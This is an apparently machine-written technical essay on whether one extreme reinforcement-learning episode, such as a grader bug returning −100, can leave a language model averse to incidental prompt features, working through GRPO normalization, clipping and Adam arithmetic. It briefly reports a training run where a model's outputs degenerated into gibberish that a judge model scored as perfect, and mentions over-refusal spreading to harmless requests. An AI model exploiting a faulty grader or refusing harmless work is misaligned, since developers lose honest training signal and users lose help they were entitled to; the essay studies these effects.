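# Single extreme training episodes and the irrelevant context a model may associate with them

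## The question, and the training concepts needed to ask it

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make better-scoring attempts more likely. Each scored attempt is called an episode, or rollout. In most runs the scores stay within a narrow range, but occasionally a software fault or a rare event in the task gives an episode a score far outside it. Because the algorithm scales each episode's effect on the weights by its score, such an episode might leave the model with a lasting aversion to something that merely happened to be present, or a lasting preference for it.

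Suppose a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code to complete a task, is trained with a grader that runs some tests and returns a reward between 0 and 1. In one episode, a bug makes the grader return −100. The prompt for that episode mentions a customer named Alice and includes a YAML file (YAML is a plain-text configuration format). Neither has anything to do with the penalty. Does the model later avoid YAML, or treat a user called Alice differently from a user called Maria?

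The name and the file are incidental features of this extreme episode because they were present but had no part in causing its reward. If a tester later puts Alice or a YAML file into fresh prompts to see whether behaviour changes, that feature serves as a cue. The tester is looking for a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to approach, avoid, refuse or favour something across many prompts, rather than one odd answer.

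Graders do fail in practice. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a training run in which a second language model judged solutions to maths problems. The reward suddenly jumped to near perfect. The solutions began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge happened to give full marks. The false rewards in that run were at the top of the normal range and recurred over many episodes, whereas the −100 in the Alice case is far outside the range and occurs once.

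### From a score to a change in the weights

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, lays out the training loop. The model receives a prompt and samples a response, often several responses to the same prompt. The grader, which may be a set of tests or another model, turns each response into a number. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the score that one would have expected on that prompt. The difference is the advantage: positive if the episode went better than expected, negative if it went worse. The algorithm then changes the weights according to

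$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the direction to move the weights to make that response more likely. The advantage A multiplies this direction, so a large positive advantage produces a big step towards the response, and a negative one reverses the step. The sum runs over a batch of B episodes, and the algorithm averages their steps into one change. The learning rate α, a small number that the developers choose, scales this change to give one update to the weights.

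The method that matters most for what follows is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which gets its baseline by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and taking their mean reward. Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at the Alice prompt. Seven earn a reward of 1 and the eighth meets the bug. The mean is −11.6, so the eighth attempt has an advantage of about −88 and each of the others about +12.6. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove. So the bug does two things at once: it pushes one response down hard and it pushes seven ordinary ones up. All eight answered the same prompt, which means that the name Alice stands behind the upward pushes as well as the downward one. (Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's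 rewards, which shrinks these figures a great deal.)

### One number for every token

A language model produces its response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The log-probability of the response is a sum over those tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the reward is a single score given at the end of the attempt, the same advantage multiplies every token's term in the sum. Mishra and colleagues state as a theorem that GRPO gives identical credit to the decisive step in an argument and the filler around it. When the advantage is negative, the update discourages all steps of the response uniformly (*InT*, 2026). Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", since perhaps a minute of work yields one number, which is spread over every token.

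In the penalized episode, the agent may have opened the YAML file, found the fault, written a correct fix and signed off politely. All of these actions receive the −88 reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a long response receives a single final reward, it is difficult to know which tokens were responsible. The problem is worse with a grader bug, because the cause lies outside the episode and even a perfect method of assigning credit could not trace the penalty to any of the tokens.

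Lambert explains that standard code masks prompt tokens out of the calculation because the aim is not to train the model to predict prompts. The update therefore does not make the word "Alice" in the prompt less likely. It changes the probability of the agent's own words given a prompt that contains "Alice". Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, similarly describes reward as raising the weight of certain kinds of actions in certain kinds of situations. This leaves open which features define a kind of situation. Turner imagines an agent that earns reward for putting away trash in a room that happens to be blue, and asks why its training would not produce thoughts centred on blue walls. He uses the case to question why anyone would single out thoughts about reward for special attention, and does not predict that agents will become fixated on walls. His example raises the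 same problem as the Alice case, because no term in the formula distinguishes the trash from the wall.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, usually trains a second network to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come. PPO can therefore give different tokens different advantages. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) draws this contrast with GRPO. This is of limited help with a grader bug, because PPO passes the gap between the actual and predicted reward back from the end of the episode, shrinking it at each token. With a decay factor of 0.95 per token, the value in one of Lambert's code examples, an unpredicted −100 at the last token becomes about −60 ten tokens earlier and about −0.6 a hundred tokens earlier. A token's share of the blame then depends on how close it is to the end, whether or not it caused the penalty.

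Some methods assign credit more finely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a review, counts 56 core methods of assigning credit in language-model reinforcement learning. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) reports that adding token-level rewards to GRPO improved results in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark tested, which suggests that uniform credit limits performance even when the grader works. Conclusions about Alice in a particular run therefore depend on which scheme the run used. Uniform credit is a common default, and the rest of the argument assumes it unless stated otherwise.

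### Why incidental features normally cancel

Under uniform credit, every successful episode reinforces whatever irrelevant habits the model showed in it, and every failed episode discourages them. This seems likely to teach the model superstitions, but it is usually expected to do little harm because the effects average out over many episodes.

Suppose 100 episodes in a batch of 1,000 involve YAML, and YAML has no bearing on success. Each of the 100 beats its baseline or falls short of it at random, with an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5. The pushes towards and away from YAML sum to roughly zero, with a typical leftover of 5 (0.5 times the square root of 100), and the leftover from the next batch is equally likely to point either way. Running the tests before handing in the work does cause success, so it gets a push in the same direction from episode after episode.

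Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, gave this idea a general form, as an explanation of why neural networks learn patterns when they have the capacity to memorize. His smallest case has two training examples, a and b. Each could improve in two equally good ways, one that also helps the other example and one that helps only itself. Adding the two gradients gives

$$g = g_{a_1} + 2\,g_{ab} + g_{b_1}$$

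When the gradients of two examples are added, the direction they share counts twice and the directions specific to each count once. For m examples with gradients of about equal length, the length of the sum grows as m if the gradients all point the same way, but only as √m if they are unrelated. With 1,000 gradients of unit length, the sum has a length of 1,000 if they are aligned and about 32 if unrelated.

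The argument here depends on the gradients being about equally long. Chatterjee states this assumption explicitly and considers it reasonable near the start of training, when nothing has yet led the network to treat examples very differently. An extreme episode breaks it. If an advantage of −88 reached the weights undiminished, it would outweigh the typical YAML leftover of 5 by more than seventeen to one, and nothing else in the batch would be large enough to cancel it. The whole case for taking the Alice question seriously is that averaging protects a model from coincidences only while no single coincidence has much more weight than the others.

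The protection may also weaken as training goes on. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) argues that Chatterjee's intuition holds only at the very beginning, since a few difficult examples dominate the gradient once the network handles the ordinary ones. Chatterjee's own measurements show something like this. When he trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits with a quarter or half of the labels scrambled, the correctly labelled digits at first contributed more to the fall in the loss. After a few steps the corrupted ones contributed more, because the network had by then fitted the rest. Similarly, Mishra and colleagues point out that in GRPO a prompt contributes nothing when all its responses earn the same reward, because their advantages are zero. Late in a run, when the model solves many tasks every time, a reward of −100 would therefore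 compete with less signal from ordinary episodes.

That last step is an inference. Chatterjee studied a network with a single hidden layer, trained on labelled images, and the arithmetic of sums carries over to language models more safely than the measurements do. A direction can also dominate the sum without the model learning a general aversion. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) summarizes follow-up work in which directions that many examples support underlie generalization, while idiosyncratic ones promote memorization. A push that comes from only one episode is idiosyncratic by definition, so on that reading the Alice episode is more likely to leave a narrow trace of the episode than a general aversion.

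### One update and one example

A report that a model learned from "one example" can mean that it learned from one update, which is a single change to the weights, or from one item of training data, which may be used in thousands of updates. The difference matters for nearly all the evidence on this question.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single maths problem. Its score on MATH500, a standard test, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training repeated that one problem many times. They filled each batch with copies of it, so that each step drew 1,024 responses and made 8 updates, and they trained for up to about 2,000 steps, or some 16,000 updates and two million episodes. The reward was an ordinary 0 or 1 throughout. *Mirage or Method*, a 2025 follow-up, adds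 that one-example training generally works for the kind of task the example belongs to, and that such gains depend on abilities the model already had.

By contrast, the −100 Alice episode would shape the weights in a handful of updates at most before the run discarded it. Algorithms of this family learn from recent samples and do not store old ones, and Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. Even Chatterjee's network trained on each corrupted digit about 170 times. Evidence from repeated training can show what a network is able to absorb from one item, but it does not by itself show that the network would absorb the same thing from a single oversized step.

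### Four claims to judge separately

The statement "One bad episode taught the model to avoid YAML" combines four claims. All four must be true, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next. If each independently had an even chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be one in sixteen. No known experiment tests them together on a language model. Fear conditioning, in which an animal comes to fear a neutral signal that preceded a shock, makes the hypothesis easy to imagine but doesn't show whether any part of it is true.

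1. The update is large enough. A −100 in the log is not a −100 in the weights, because several steps between the two can shrink it.

2. The update reaches incidental features. A large change could make that one response less likely, or degrade the model's writing in general, and leave its handling of YAML no different from its handling of any other format.

3. The effect lasts through later training. A run may continue for thousands of updates after the bug. If avoiding YAML costs the model reward, those updates will push against it; if it costs nothing, they may leave it alone. *Shard Theory*, an essay that reasons from how a baby learns to want a lollipop, holds that a reinforced pattern gathers further staying power if the path to the reward "wasn't a fluke". A grader bug is a fluke, so on that account the pattern would get no second helping. The essay offers a theory of learning, though,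 and no measurement of how quickly an unrepeated change fades.

4. The effect is a disposition and not only recall of the episode. Suppose the model, given the original prompt word for word, now avoids its original answer. That shows a trace of the episode. An aversion to YAML would have to appear with other customers, other tasks and other files, and it would have to be absent when the same tasks come in a different format.

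## Calculating how large an update one episode can make

The grader's −100 goes through several calculations before it affects the weights. A typical run subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the spread of the group's rewards, caps the length of the combined gradient, and passes that gradient to an optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes. Some runs leave out some of these steps, so the same bug can produce an ordinary update in one run and a very large one in another.

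### Dividing by the spread of the group

Standard GRPO gives episode i in a group of G episodes the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. (The code adds a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero.) An extreme reward lies far from the mean, but it also inflates s, and this limits the advantage it can get.

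Suppose the outlier lies a distance D from the mean. Distances from a mean always add up to zero, so those of the other G − 1 episodes add up to −D. Their squares sum to at least D²/(G − 1), the value they take when those episodes all have the same reward. Adding the outlier's own D² gives a total of at least D²G/(G − 1). The population standard deviation divides the total by G and takes the square root, so s is at least D/√(G − 1), and

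$$|A_i| \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

Code that uses the sample standard deviation divides by G − 1 instead of G, which lowers the limit to (G − 1)/√G. With eight episodes in a group, the limit is 2.65 using the population standard deviation and 2.47 using the sample standard deviation. With sixteen, the limits are 3.87 and 3.75.

The rewards in the Alice group have a sample standard deviation of 35.7. Dividing by it turns the penalized attempt's advantage of −88.4 into −2.47 and gives each of the other seven attempts +0.35. If the bug had returned −1 instead, the mean would be 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.71, but the advantages would still be −2.47 and +0.35. They would also be the same if the attempt had received the correct reward of 0 for failing the tests. After the division, the update doesn't reflect how extreme the penalty was, and the attempt counts only as one failure alongside seven successes.

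However, a lone failure or success gets the largest weight the formula allows. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) examines lucky guesses. If only one answer in a group of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87, whether the model reasoned its way there or guessed. In an evenly split group, each correct answer gets 1. Blind guessing on a four-option question produces four correct answers in 16 on average, so a group with only one is doing worse than chance, yet that answer still gets 3.87. Lucky guesses can also occur on open-ended questions. In a set of about 7,400 maths problems, 56% had short numeric or categorical answers, and a model that always answered "2" would score 2.7%.

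*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) calculates the effect of the opposite error, in which the grader fails a correct attempt. If the grader wrongly fails one of eight correct attempts, group normalization gives that attempt −2.47 and each of the others +0.35, the same figures as in the Alice group. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of correct attempts, 15% of the groups that should have been all correct show a false difference of this kind, and at an error rate of 10%, 57% do. Under group normalization, an unreliable grader therefore often produces the same update as a rare −100 bug.

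Sakib also trained a 2-billion-parameter tool-using agent with a 10% error rate. In some runs, errors affected attempts independently. In others, an error failed every correct attempt in a group, so it never created a false difference between attempts in that group. The average height of the validation curve differed by 0.003 between the two designs, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to +0.033. Three seeds per design are too few to exclude a small effect, but the result suggests that frequent errors with the maximum weight had little effect on overall learning. Sakib measured task success and did not look for aversions to incidental features.

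The limit assumes a single outlier. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the general case, in which artificial zero-reward samples are added to a group where every attempt succeeded. By its formula, two zeros in a group of eight get advantages of −1.62 each, and four get −0.94 each. Each failed episode therefore gets a smaller penalty when a bug affects half the group than when it affects a single attempt.

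Normalization also changes the advantages of the other seven attempts. Suppose four of them succeeded and three failed. If the eighth were an ordinary failure, successes would get +0.94 and failures −0.94. If it scores −100 instead, the successes get +0.37 and the other three failures +0.34, so the update reinforces those failures almost as strongly as the successes. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) reports a similar loss in a test with contaminated rewards, where standard normalization retained 3.6% of the contrast between the clean responses.

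How much an advantage of −2.47 matters depends on the rest of the batch. Every group with varying rewards contributes the same total of squared advantages, and in a group of eight, a lone outlier accounts for seven eighths of that total. If the batch has 125 such groups, the outlier contributes 0.7% of the batch's total. Late in training, when perhaps only six groups still vary, it contributes 15%.

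### The number of scores behind the standard deviation

The limit grows with the number of scores the code pools, which may differ from the nominal group size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an agent set-up that treats each step of an attempt as a separate sample. With four attempts of about 50 steps each, the code computes the standard deviation over as many as 200 scores. A single step with an extreme reward could then get an advantage of about 14.

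Some runs divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. *TRiMS* (2026) made this change to GRPO because a lone success in a group received too much weight and destabilized training. The change works as intended when rewards are 0 and 1, but it gives a lone −100 more weight relative to other episodes. In a batch of 1,024 episodes that includes the Alice group, with about half of the episodes successful, the standard deviation is about 3.2. The penalized attempt therefore gets −88.4/3.2, or about −28, while an ordinary attempt in an evenly split group gets ±0.16. Because every advantage is divided by the same number, the outlier remains as large relative to the others as it was in the raw rewards.

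### Runs that do not divide at all

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. They objected that dividing gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, since nearly all the rewards in such groups agree. Without the division, a reward of −100 among seven zeros becomes an advantage of −87.5. The Alice attempt's advantage stays at −88.4, about 177 times the ±0.5 of an attempt in an evenly split group. A related method, RLOO, compares each episode's reward with the average of the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by G/(G − 1), so a reward of −100 among zeros gives an advantage of −100.

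Developers have good reasons to leave out the division, especially when the grader gives scores on a scale. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that the division makes a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 look much like one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the first group contains far larger differences in quality. Training improved faster without it. (That set-up then multiplies all advantages by 6, which makes an outlier no larger relative to the rest.) *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helped when a learned reward model gave noisy scores on a continuous scale, but made little difference when a checker returned 0 or 1. The case for removing the division is therefore strongest with graders that can return arbitrary numbers, which have more ways to return an absurd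 score than graders that return only pass or fail.

The length of a response also affects the size of the update. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so each token in a 200-token response gets ten times the push of each token in a 2,000-token response with the same advantage. Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, so the push on each token doesn't depend on the response's length, and a long penalized episode has a larger total effect than a short one.

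DQN, DeepMind's 2013 system for learning to play Atari games, handled rewards of very different sizes more bluntly, by replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This let DeepMind use one learning rate for games with very different scoring, but it treated large and small rewards alike. In the Alice case, the same method would change the reward from −100 to −1 and, without division, the advantage from −88.4 to −1.75.

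### What PPO clipping limits

GRPO inherits clipping from PPO. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. If the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio falls below a threshold, often 0.8. Clipping does not limit the size of the advantage itself.

Clipping limits the ratio but not the advantage, as Wang, Basu and colleagues point out. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the full advantage enters the gradient, so clipping never acts in a run that makes one update per batch. In a run that makes four, clipping can stop the last three from pushing the same tokens further down, but it can't undo an overshoot in the first. The clipping threshold also doesn't usually depend on the rewards. In *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved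 LLM Reasoning*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) criticize GRPO for keeping the threshold fixed however erratic the rewards in a batch are.

### Capping the length of the gradient

Gradient-norm clipping is a separate safeguard, which acts on the combined gradient g of the whole batch. If the length of g exceeds a threshold c, the code shortens it:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

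Clipping a gradient by its norm multiplies every component by the same factor, so the gradient becomes shorter but keeps its direction. If an outlier set that direction before clipping, it still sets it afterward.

In an example batch of 1,000 episodes, 999 have gradients of length 1 and the outlier has a gradient of length 100. A run without division could produce this ratio if the responses themselves have log-probability gradients of similar length. If the 999 ordinary gradients are unrelated, their sum has a length of about 32. Adding the outlier at a right angle to that sum brings the total length to about 105. If the clipping threshold is 32, the length of an ordinary batch's gradient, clipping multiplies everything by 0.30. The result has a component of 30 along the outlier's gradient and 9.5 along the combined gradient of the other 999 episodes. The update has a normal length, but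 one episode has determined most of its direction and the rest of the batch has lost 70% of its effect.

If each of the 999 ordinary gradients had a tenth of its length along one common direction, they would add up to about 100 along it and match the outlier. A larger batch could also match it, but with unrelated gradients this would take about 10,000 ordinary episodes.

The threshold also has to be close to the run's usual gradient length to have any effect. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives 1.0 as an example of a threshold. If the code averages over the 1,000 episodes in the example, the ordinary gradient has a length of 0.032 and the one with the outlier has a length of 0.105, so a threshold of 1.0 would clip neither. A run that uses gradient clipping therefore may not have clipped the gradient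 at the step with the bug.

### How far Adam moves a weight

Language-model training generally uses the optimizer Adam or a close variant. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed it to keep two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v):

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

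Here g is the gradient for that one weight and α is the learning rate. The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly past gradients fade from the averages. The formulas omit a correction for the first steps of training and a small constant in the denominator. Multiplying every gradient in the run by 100 would multiply both m and √v by 100, leaving the updates unchanged. A gradient's effect therefore depends on its size relative to recent gradients for the same weight.

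The extreme case is a weight whose gradient has been zero for a long time and then receives a single spike. Just after the spike, m is (1 − β₁)g and v is (1 − β₂)g². The size of g cancels, and the step is

$$|\Delta\theta| = \alpha\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}$$

With β₁ = 0.9, this step is 3.2 times the learning rate if β₂ = 0.999 and 0.45 times the learning rate if β₂ = 0.95. A spike a million times larger would produce the same step. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, the default β₂ in the software library PyTorch is 0.999, while the developers of Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 used 0.95.

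A succession of large gradients can produce a step larger than the figure for β₂ = 0.999, which Kingma and Ba present as an upper bound on any step. Miahi and Belilovsky simulated 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by constant large ones. The step peaked at 6.6 times the learning rate after the twelfth large gradient, about twice the step after a single large gradient.

Even a single spike goes on moving the weight after its own update, because m fades gradually. If all later gradients for the weight are zero, each step is β₁/√β₂ times the one before. The steps form a geometric series, whose sum is

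$$\alpha\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}} \cdot \frac{1}{1-\beta_1/\sqrt{\beta_2}}$$

This gives a total of about 32 learning rates for β₂ = 0.999 and about 6 for β₂ = 0.95. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a series with the same ratio to prove that the summed updates between isolated gradients stay bounded under Adam. With β₂ = 0.999, a bug that caused twelve equal spikes in a row would move the weight about 128 learning rates in total, four times as far as one spike.

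A weight that ordinary training pushes steadily in one direction moves about one learning rate per step, or 1,000 learning rates over 1,000 steps. The spike's movement of 32 learning rates is about 3% of that, and its movement of 6 is 0.6%. A weight whose gradients change sign at random drifts about 32 learning rates over the same run (the square root of 1,000). One spike can therefore move a weight at most about as far as a whole run of random drift, which is far less than consistent training would move it.

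These totals assume zero gradients before and after the spike, a constant learning rate and nothing else changing the weights. Zero gradients are unrealistic for most weights, since Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at every step. With ordinary gradients, v is already large when the spike arrives. A spike about as large as the usual batch gradient then moves the weight by about one learning rate in total, and a spike three times as large moves it by about three learning rates. The total approaches the limits of 32 and 6 only when the spike is about 100 times the usual batch gradient.

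The outlier in the batch of 1,000 falls well short of that. Its gradient is 100 times as large as any other episode's but only about three times as large as an ordinary batch's, so if it affects the weights evenly, it moves a typical weight by about three learning rates. Clipping at the usual length reduces this to about one. When dividing by the group's standard deviation, the outlier counts at most 2.65 times as much as an ordinary episode and moves a typical weight by less than 0.1 learning rates.

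Some weights may nevertheless meet the extreme assumptions. A language model represents each token by a row of numbers in an input table. The row for a rare name receives a gradient only when that name occurs in a batch, and it receives one even if the name is in the prompt, whose tokens are not training targets. If the name occurs in one prompt in the entire run, its row gets an isolated gradient spike and can move by the full 32 or 6 learning rates. (This does not apply to models that use the same table for input and output, because every row then receives gradients constantly.) The size of the −100 penalty hardly matters for these weights, because any episode with a non-zero advantage would move them by about the same amount.

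A very large spike also inflates v, which shrinks the later steps of ordinary training. After a spike 100 times the usual batch gradient, ordinary steps for that weight fall to about 30% of their normal size if β₂ is 0.999, and they are still below half their normal size 1,000 steps later. If β₂ is 0.95, they fall to under 5% but recover within about 200 steps. The higher setting therefore lets the spike move the weight further and also slows the correction afterward.

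All these changes are small in absolute terms. At the learning rate of 0.000003 that Miahi and Belilovsky used, a total change of 32 times the learning rate is about 0.0001, and one of 6 times is about 0.00002. A typical weight in the models they examined is about 0.01. Those models compute with rounded weights, and a weight of that size has to change by roughly 0.00004 before its rounded value reliably changes. The smaller total would therefore often have no immediate effect, although the trainer keeps an unrounded copy of the weights, where the change can add to later ones. Changes this small are not necessarily harmless, because ordinary updates in their runs also left about 99% of the rounded weights unchanged at each step, and the models still learned.

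### Which runs are exposed

The table applies these calculations to one outlier in a batch of 1,000 episodes, assuming the gradients of the ordinary episodes are unrelated to one another. The last column gives the total movement of a weight, including later movement due to momentum.

| Configuration | Outlier's gradient relative to an ordinary episode's | Movement in learning rates |
|---|---|---|
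| Division by the group's standard deviation, G = 8 | up to 2.65 times | less than 0.1 |
| No division, gradient clipped at its usual length | 100 times before clipping | about 1 |
| No division, clipping absent or too loose to act | 100 times | about 3 |
| Weight with no other gradients, in any of these runs | any size above zero | about 32 (β₂ = 0.999) or 6 (β₂ = 0.95) |
| Plain gradient descent without division or clipping | 100 times | grows with the penalty |

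Plain gradient descent only multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so it puts no upper limit on the update, but language-model developers rarely use it. Among realistic configurations, one extreme episode can cause a large update in those that omit the division or compute it over many scores, don't clip rewards, and clip the gradient loosely or not at all. Small batches increase the risk. With 100 episodes instead of 1,000, the same outlier is ten times as large as the ordinary batch gradient, and in an unclipped run with β₂ = 0.999 it moves a typical weight by nearly ten times the learning rate.

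In a standard GRPO run with small groups, the −100 penalty doesn't produce an unusually large update. If a model in such a run became averse to YAML after the bug, the size of the penalty couldn't explain it, and any lone failure in a group of successes should be able to cause the same aversion.

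## Working out which features of an episode the update reaches

The −100 penalty could change how the model handles the coding task, the name Alice or YAML files, or it could change little beyond its response to that exact prompt. The size of the update doesn't determine which of these happens. A short formula for how one training step affects the model's response to a different prompt shows which factors matter.

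### The effect of one step on another prompt

Suppose the model gives response y to prompt x and receives advantage A, and the algorithm takes one plain gradient step with learning rate α. For another prompt x′ and a possible response y′, the log-probability then changes by roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \alpha \, A \, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x'),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \big\rangle$$

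The step moves each weight by αA times the trained response's gradient for that weight. The angle brackets stand for the sum, over all weights, of the trained response's gradient times the new response's gradient, and αA times this sum gives the change. The sum is positive if the same weight changes would make both responses more likely, near zero if the responses depend on different weights, and negative if they need opposite changes. A penalty therefore lowers the probability of responses whose gradients resemble that of the penalized response.

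Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), derives a token-by-token version of this formula for GRPO and splits the sum of products into three factors. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a change in the model's raw scores for the next token in one context carries over to another. The gap between the model's prediction and the trained token determines the strength of the update, so a surprising token has more effect than an expected one. The third factor accounts for the requirement that probabilities add up to one.

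The kernel determines whether Alice matters. It depends on the network's current weights, so its measure of how similar two prompts are may differ from a person's. In a small test with handwritten digits, Ren trained a network for one step on an image of a 4. The network became more likely to label a 9 as a 4, while its predictions for a 0 hardly changed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, where a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them. Over-refusal is probably the most familiar example of avoidance spreading by similarity in language models.

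### A model with three features

A policy with only three weights is small enough to work through by hand. Its prompts can have three features: the task type, the name Alice and a YAML file. Each feature x is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The policy either edits the file or declines, and it edits with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_{\text{task}}x_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{Alice}}x_{\text{Alice}} + w_{\text{YAML}}x_{\text{YAML}})}}$$

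All weights start at 0, so p is 0.50 for every prompt. In one episode, all three features are present, the policy edits the file, and the advantage is −4. The gradient of log p with respect to each feature's weight is 1 − p, or 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, each weight changes by 0.5 × (−4) × 0.5 = −1.

| Features a new prompt shares with the episode | Sum of weights | Probability of editing |
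|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| The name only | −1 | 0.27 |
| The name and YAML | −2 | 0.12 |
| All three | −3 | 0.05 |

The policy now edits much less often for Alice, even on a different task with a different kind of file. The update gives the three features equal blame because nothing in a single episode separates them, much as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a model of animal conditioning. (With the Alice attempt's normalized advantage of −2.47, the name-only probability would be 0.35.)

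The influence formula would have predicted 0.30 for the name-only prompt and 0.11 for the original one. It assumes a small step, so it is least accurate for an extreme episode.

The table also leaves out the other seven attempts in the Alice group, which share the name and whose advantages balance the penalty. If all eight had edited the file, their gradients in this model would be identical and the weights would not change, so the update can reach the name only if the attempts did different things. In a real network, the same cancellation occurs over any opening words that all eight responses share, provided the code gives every token equal weight. The remaining update comes from the points where the penalized response differed from the others.

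### What later episodes correct

Suppose that after the penalty the name recurs in prompts without the other two features, and that editing has an advantage of +1 while declining has an advantage of 0. The first three successful edits raise the name's weight from −1 to −0.63, then −0.31, then −0.02, which brings the probability of editing back to 0.50. The policy has to edit to get the reward, and at first it edits on only 27% of these prompts, so three successes take about nine prompts on average.

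A policy that avoids editing is slow to correct the avoidance because it rarely tries an edit. On the original combination of features, where the probability of editing is 0.05, the policy would need about 21 prompts on average before it tried editing again. A group of eight attempts would include at least one edit about a third of the time.

If Alice never recurs, the weight on her name stays at −1. Successful edits for other customers restore the weights for the task and for YAML, but the gradient for her name is zero in each of those updates. Once the other two weights have returned to 0, an Alice prompt at the end of the run would still have a 27% chance of an edit, even if it involved the same task and YAML. In this model, the associations most likely to survive are therefore those with things that the rest of the run never mentions.

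### Where a real network departs from this model

A language model represents each context as a long list of numbers, called a feature vector, rather than giving "Alice" a separate weight. The vectors for unrelated contexts overlap heavily. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of different samples, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. In the three-weight model, the similarity is 0.58 between the penalized prompt and a prompt that shares only the name Alice. Two ordinary samples in a real network can therefore be about as similar as those two prompts.

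Tomihari splits the tangent kernel into a part that depends on this similarity and a part that depends on how the feature vectors change. He proves that if the similarities are never negative, the first part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token in every context. A penalty reverses the sign, so the first part then lowers the sampled token most in every context, and only the strength varies. Most of an aversion specific to Alice would then have to come from the second part. A drop in editing for Alice is also weak evidence of such an aversion by itself, because editing for Maria may have dropped nearly as much.

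Direct measurements also suggest that an update affects the same response in other contexts. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, took pairs of steps from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They trained a model on one step of each pair for a single gradient update and measured how the probability of the other changed. Probabilities shifted noticeably, and most strongly when the two steps had the same action but different inputs. Similarly, Ren found that supervised training on question–answer pairs made a model more confident in giving the answer to one question in reply to another, though that training was repeated many times.

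Tokens within a response also differ in how much they influence the update. A token the model chose with probability 0.01 has a gap of 0.99 between prediction and outcome, while one chosen with probability 0.99 has a gap of 0.01. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that low-probability tokens have disproportionately large gradients that align closely with the full update. If the penalized response did one unusual thing, such as converting the YAML file to another format, the update would probably affect that behavior more than the routine edits around it.

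The overlap also affects how well later training can correct the update. In the three-weight model, a name that never recurs keeps its weight, but in a real network, training on successful edits for other customers also changes weights used by prompts about Alice, so it could undo much of a general reluctance to edit. It would do less to remove any difference between how the model treats Alice and Maria, since only weights specific to the name can hold that difference.

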